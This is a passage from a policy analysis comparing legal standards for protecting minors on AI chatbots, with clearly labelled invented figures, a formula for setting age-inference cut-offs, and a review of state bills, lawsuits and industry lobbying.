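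OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens before the eight states sued, so their suits did not prompt the launch. Florida sued before the launch, but only by eleven weeks, and OpenAI had already promised a separate teenage experience in September 2025. The company also had a reason to act because SB 1119, a pending bill, would require many of the same features. The suits may still influence how well the product works, since OpenAI now has to defend it in court.

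Voluntary changes are also easy to reverse. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, around the time of Italy's order, and restored it the next month for people who had joined before the change. A settlement with public terms can prevent this, such as Meta's $18 billion social media settlement of August 2026, which includes outside audits and targets for age checks. The chatbot settlements of January 2026 have no such public terms, and OpenAI remains free to loosen its age prediction or parental controls wherever a statute doesn't require them.

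## How do the standards compare when applied to the same chatbot?

A company with users in several countries can face all four triggers at once. Suppose it runs a general chatbot with 50 million users, 3 million of them minors. The minimum age is 13, and nobody checks the birth dates users enter. Of the minors, 1.2 million gave their true age and 1.8 million gave an adult's birth date. All figures for this chatbot are invented.

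The company could also run an age-inference system on the accounts with adult birth dates. If the system caught two-thirds of the minors who lied about their age and wrongly flagged 5% of adults, it would find another 1.2 million minors but also restrict 2.35 million adults.

| Trigger | Minors who get protection | What the provider must do | What it must collect | How it could avoid the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
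| Actual knowledge | 1.2 million | Protect the accounts that gave a minor's age, and act on later notices | Nothing new | Stop asking for birth dates |
| Audience composition, with a threshold of 20% | None, because minors are 6% of users | Nothing | A count of its audience | Sign up more adults |
| Likely access | 3 million if it protects everyone; 2.4 million if it uses inference | Assess its audience, record the result, then protect everyone or sort users | An estimate of its audience, and data for any sorting | Keep minors out with effective checks, or show that the law doesn't cover chatbots like its own |
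| Check ages or protect everyone | 3 million if it protects everyone; about 2.7 million if a check just meets New York's error limits | Withhold the listed features until it has checked a user | An age result for up to 48.8 million accounts | Fit an exemption, or leave the state |

The actual-knowledge row assumes a law like SB 243 that protects everyone under 18. Under COPPA the figure would be close to zero, because the chatbot turns away anyone who admits to being under 13. A duty based on actual knowledge is also the easiest to avoid, which is partly why the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2025) withdrew its support for SB 243. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance made the same objection to a Hawaii bill, SB 3001, in March 2026 (testimony in the same file as Hayashi, 2026). California's age signals will make the duty harder to avoid from 2027.

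The audience row depends almost entirely on the number that legislators choose. A threshold of one million minors would cover the chatbot easily.

The likely-access and check-or-protect standards reach similar numbers of minors but affect adults differently. A likely-access law might let the company infer users' ages, which most adults would never notice. New York would not accept this system, because it misses a third of the minors it needs to find and the state allows a miss rate of at most 15%. The company would have to use a stricter check, which would turn away more adults. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the law exempts chatbots that a business uses only internally, so the company could sell a staff version to employers without checking ages, but its consumer version would still be covered.

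### Choosing a cut-off for one user

A provider that sorts its users has to decide how sure it must be before it treats somebody as a minor. Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, A the cost of wrongly restricting an adult, and M the cost of leaving a minor unprotected. If the provider restricts the user, the expected cost is (1 − p) × A. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × M. Restricting the user is the better choice when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × A, which means:

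p > A ÷ (A + M)

If M is nine times A, the cut-off is a 10% chance that the user is a minor. The provider should then restrict even a user who is 85% likely to be an adult, because failing to protect a minor would be much worse than restricting an adult.

For users of the invented chatbot who gave an adult birth date, p starts at 1.8 ÷ 48.8, or 3.7%. The inference system flags 1.2 million minors and 2.35 million adults among them, so p rises to 34% for flagged users and falls to 1.3% for the rest. The right decision for each group depends on the feature. The costs below are also invented.

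| Feature | M as a multiple of A | Cut-off | Users the system flags (34%) | Users it doesn't flag (1.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | 99 | 1% | Restrict | Restrict |
| Playing a devoted friend | 9 | 10% | Restrict | Allow |
| Remembering earlier chats | 1 | 50% | Allow | Allow |

Given these values, a typed birth date and background age inference are not enough to allow sexual role-play, so adults who want it would have to prove their age. Age inference alone is enough for the chatbot to play a devoted friend. Memory should be off for the 1.2 million users who said they were minors and on for everyone else. For a suicide hotline referral, A is about zero because adults in crisis need the number too, so the provider should show it to everyone.

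A provider that moves people between a teenage version and an adult version, as OpenAI does, applies one cut-off to all the features that differ between them. Any cut-off in this range will be too lax for sexual role-play or too strict for memory.

The formula treats all minors alike, but leaving a 13-year-old unprotected is usually worse than leaving a 17-year-old unprotected. Suppose M is 20 times A for a 13-year-old and twice A for a 17-year-old. The chatbot should restrict a user who has a 5% chance of being 13 and a 95% chance of being an adult, since 0.05 × 20 = 1 is more than 0.95. It should not restrict a user who has a 30% chance of being 17 and a 70% chance of being an adult, since 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 is less than 0.7. An estimate of the user's likely age is therefore more useful than just the probability that the user is under 18.

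M also has to be a net figure, because a restriction can harm a minor as well as protect her. New York's limit on old information could make a chatbot forget that a teenager had mentioned suicide, which may do her more harm than remembering it would. In that case M is negative, and no cut-off can justify the rule.

### Who decides what the mistakes cost

A company left to itself will set its cut-off using its own costs. Suppose a misclassified adult costs the company $20 on average in lost subscriptions. New York's maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, but if the attorney general pursued only one violation in 5,000, the expected penalty would be $5. The company's cut-off would be 20 ÷ (20 + 5), or 80%, and it would restrict almost no one who hadn't admitted to being a minor. Private lawsuits and bad publicity raise its M, which is one reason campaigners want families to be able to sue.

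Legislators can bypass the company's calculation by limiting errors directly. New York limits missed minors but not misclassified adults, which amounts to setting A at zero and is hard to defend for a feature like memory. A regulator could instead publish a ratio of M to A for each kind of feature and require providers to show that their cut-offs follow from it. The ratio would be a political judgement, but the public could at least debate it.

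Parents are well placed to judge M for their own children, and parental controls let them act on that judgement. Adults can't adjust A in the same way, and it varies widely among them. If a selfie lifts the restriction, A may be a minute's annoyance for a forty-year-old, but it is much higher for a nineteen-year-old with no identity document.

### Feature bans and age checks

Child-safety groups tend to regard M as very large and the companies' promises as worthless. In 2025 many of them backed California's AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children AI companions unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*). Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

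They argue that milder rules fall short because disclosures don't break an emotional attachment. Tobin testified that people harmed by chatbots often understood that they were talking to software and still felt that it was a partner. Tobin also objected that SB 3001 would let a chatbot tell a child that it missed her or that nobody else understands her, and asked for a ban on such techniques when a provider "should reasonably know" that the user is a minor. Some advocates would rather have no law than a weak one. In slowtechrevolution's *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, an advocate who testified against Colorado's HB 26-1263 argues that such bills lock in weak rules and give parents a false sense of security.

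Senator Padilla has a good answer to that argument. SB 243 lost its outside audits in the legislature, but Padilla told Lima-Strong that a bill needs the governor's signature "in order to have any protections at all". California later enacted the much stricter SB 1119, which also counts against the idea that a weak first law prevents a stronger one.

Feature bans are also hard to draft. In February 2026, Hawaii's Department of the Attorney General commented on an early version of SB 3001, in testimony published in the same file as Tolentino's *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). The department thought the limits on sexually explicit images were fairly safe after *Paxton*, but it recommended deleting a ban on statements that "simulate emotional dependence" because the phrase was undefined and the ban might infringe protected speech. The bans that courts are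 most likely to uphold therefore miss much of what Tobin describes. A ban that covers only minors also requires a way to identify them. If the invented company removed its devoted-friend feature only for known minors, 1.8 million others would keep it.

ITIF opposes age checks for all users and bans for all minors. It argues that these measures would reduce adults' privacy and access, that legislators can't define the risky categories well enough, and that parents can judge better than legislators what suits their child. It prefers the approach of the CHAT Act 2.0, a revised federal bill introduced in July 2026. Under that bill, users report their own age, and minors' accounts have protective settings and a parent's contact details. But the invented chatbot already relies on self-reported ages, and 60% of its minor users lied about their age.

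ITIF's proposed child flag, which parents would set on a device, would not restrict any adults by mistake. If parents flagged half of the 1.8 million minors who lie about their age, the chatbot would protect 2.1 million minors, compared with 2.4 million under the inference system. If parents flagged only a tenth, it would protect 1.38 million. The lower figure is probably closer, because minors who lie may well have the parents who are least likely to set a flag.

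ITIF is less convincing on sycophancy. It cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and concludes that legislators should leave the trait alone. The finding supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because teenagers are unlikely to switch off a harmful feature they enjoy.

### Protecting everyone, or splitting the product

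JCOTS would address extreme harms first, for users of every age. Its recommendations include crisis protocols, an easy way to report harmful conversations, and a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals. It notes that adults have also suffered documented harm and that evidence about minors in particular is limited. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* similarly treats chatbots as products whose makers should answer for the injuries they cause to anyone.

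A suicide protocol would reach far more people at risk if it covered every user. If 0.15% of the invented chatbot's users showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the rate OpenAI has estimated for its own chatbot, a protocol for everyone would reach about 70,500 adults and 4,500 minors a week. A protocol only for known minors would reach 1,800 people.

Universal rules work less well for features that many adults want. Under the JCOTS plan, the default model would be less sycophantic, avoid human mannerisms and be unable to hold romantic or sexual conversations, but users with accounts could choose other versions. Minors' accounts would have intimate features switched off, and parents could loosen the settings. But JCOTS endorses no method of checking ages, so a fifteen-year-old whose account lists her as 25 could switch the features on. The defaults would still help minors who never look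 at the settings, and the plan may be enough where M is only moderately larger than A.

Researchers at New York University's CSMaP discuss separate versions by age as one of three options, without recommending it over the others. Separate versions let everyone know which environment a child is in, but teenagers may leave for less protected services if their version seems inferior. Keeping one product and adjusting its filters to each user's verified age avoids splitting the market, but no filter is perfect when the output is probabilistic and some users are trying to defeat it. Under the third option, risk-based regulation, providers would test their models and show how they reduce foreseeable harms. The researchers expect a mixture of parental controls, developers' safeguards and age checks, and remain sceptical of all these regimes.

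Separate versions and adjustable filters both require a company to know which users are minors. They differ mainly in how visible the restrictions are, since a teenager can compare two named versions more easily than two sets of hidden filters.

### Lobbying over scope

Industry groups have focused more on narrowing which chatbots and users the laws cover than on opposing protections for minors outright. CCIA (2025), a trade association, warned that SB 243 could treat tools for tutoring, mock interviews and customer service as companion chatbots. TechNet, which represents technology executives, argued that the definition still covered general-purpose models, which it said were much less likely to confuse users about whether they were talking to a bot, according to Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*. But Adam Raine's family doesn't allege that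 he mistook ChatGPT for a person, so a chatbot could be dangerous even if it is clearly labelled as a bot.

The industry's argument about liability is better. SB 243 already lets individuals sue, so TechNet (2026) objected that SB 300's stricter duty to "prevent" prohibited material could make even a careful company liable for a single bad output. A duty to take reasonable measures, backed by published error rates, avoids this problem without exempting anybody. Aidgentic, a small automation agency, told Hawaii's Senate that businesses that build on other companies' models can't fix flaws in them. That is true, but these businesses choose whom to serve and whether to ask for a birth date. JCOTS would make both developers and deployers responsible.

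In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying, according to California disclosure records cited by Lima-Strong. CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups and investors, $40,000. Common Sense Media reported over $94,000 and Tech Oversight's California arm $1,500. The four industry groups together spent about five times as much as the two campaign groups, though these totals include lobbying on other bills. The American Innovators Network also spent more than $50,000 on over 90 digital advertisements, some of which warned that AB 1064 would hurt classrooms.

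Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar 2026 bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All but the Georgia bill exempted chatbots built into another service. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and didn't respond when asked about its role in the exemptions.

In the same Hawaii file as Tolentino's testimony, Google backed limits on sexual content and on romantic or sentient personas for minors, which go further than disclosure. It also asked legislators to exclude users without accounts and AI built into other products, such as Google Maps and Google Docs, and to delete a clause that it read as giving individuals a right to sue. Google said that operators can meet the bill's requirements only for logged-in users. That is true of parental tools but not of crisis referrals, which Google says it already gives to users regardless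 of age.

Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told legislators in March that the exemption for built-in chatbots would cover Gemini and Meta AI. That reading seems too broad for Gemini. The wording quoted in testimony from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, exempts features inside programs that are not themselves conversational AI services, and the standalone Gemini app plainly is one. Meta AI inside Instagram is more likely to be exempt, although another part of the definition includes systems integrated into social media platforms.

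A later draft, Hawaii State Legislature's *SB3001* (2026), requires "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, rather than adopting Tobin's knowledge standard. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that even this standard could push companies towards age checks, because they can't verify that someone is a minor without invading privacy. Anonymous proofs of age weaken that claim, but few people can use them yet.

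### Matching the check to the risk

Several frameworks tie the strength of an age check to what the user wants to do. The European Commission's guidelines for online platforms recommend age verification for high-risk services such as pornography and gambling, and age estimation where a platform finds medium risks that it can't reduce by less intrusive means. Under the ICO's Children's Code, services should establish users' ages with a level of certainty that suits the risk of the data processing. Britain's Online Safety Act requires highly effective checks for pornography, and Ofcom can require them for specific parts of a service, according to CSMaP.

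Under the Commission's approach, the invented chatbot would probably need no age check to help with quadratic equations, age inference before playing a devoted friend, and proof of age before sexual role-play. The cost table gives the same results for the same reason, which is that a stronger check is worth its burden only when M is large compared with A. The guidelines don't bind chatbots that fall outside the EU's definition of an online platform, but a provider could follow them voluntarily.

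Other frameworks assess the product instead of the age check. JCOTS would replace exemptions based on use, such as customer service, with exemptions for chatbots whose operators can demonstrate a low risk or whose design limits the danger. Its examples of such designs are chatbots that prevent more than three hours of continuous use and chatbots that can't resume an earlier conversation with their memory intact. This is a better incentive because companies could avoid duties by building a safer product instead of describing it differently. Utah's HB 452 calls for developers of mental-health chatbots to test whether their output is riskier than therapy with a licensed therapist. An earlier version of California's SB 1119 would have required annual assessments of the risks that a chatbot's design and operation pose to children, according to an analysis by the state legislature.

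All these assessments need a competent reviewer. CSMaP calls risk-based regulation underspecified and possibly hard to enforce, and JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law. A state in that position may do better to prohibit a short list of features than to require risk assessments that no agency can check.

Chatbots also have no fixed body of content to assess. Many American pornography laws apply when a third of a site's material is sexual, and CSMaP notes that such a percentage is meaningless for a product that writes each reply on request. A provider can put an age check in front of memory or an erotic mode because users have to switch these on. It is much harder to place one in a conversation that begins with a love poem for English class and turns sexual forty messages later. The provider would need another classifier to track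 the subject and a rule for when to interrupt. ITIF asks whether a conversation about sexual orientation would count as sexual. If the classifier labels it that way, a sixteen-year-old who asks how to come out to his parents will be asked for identification.
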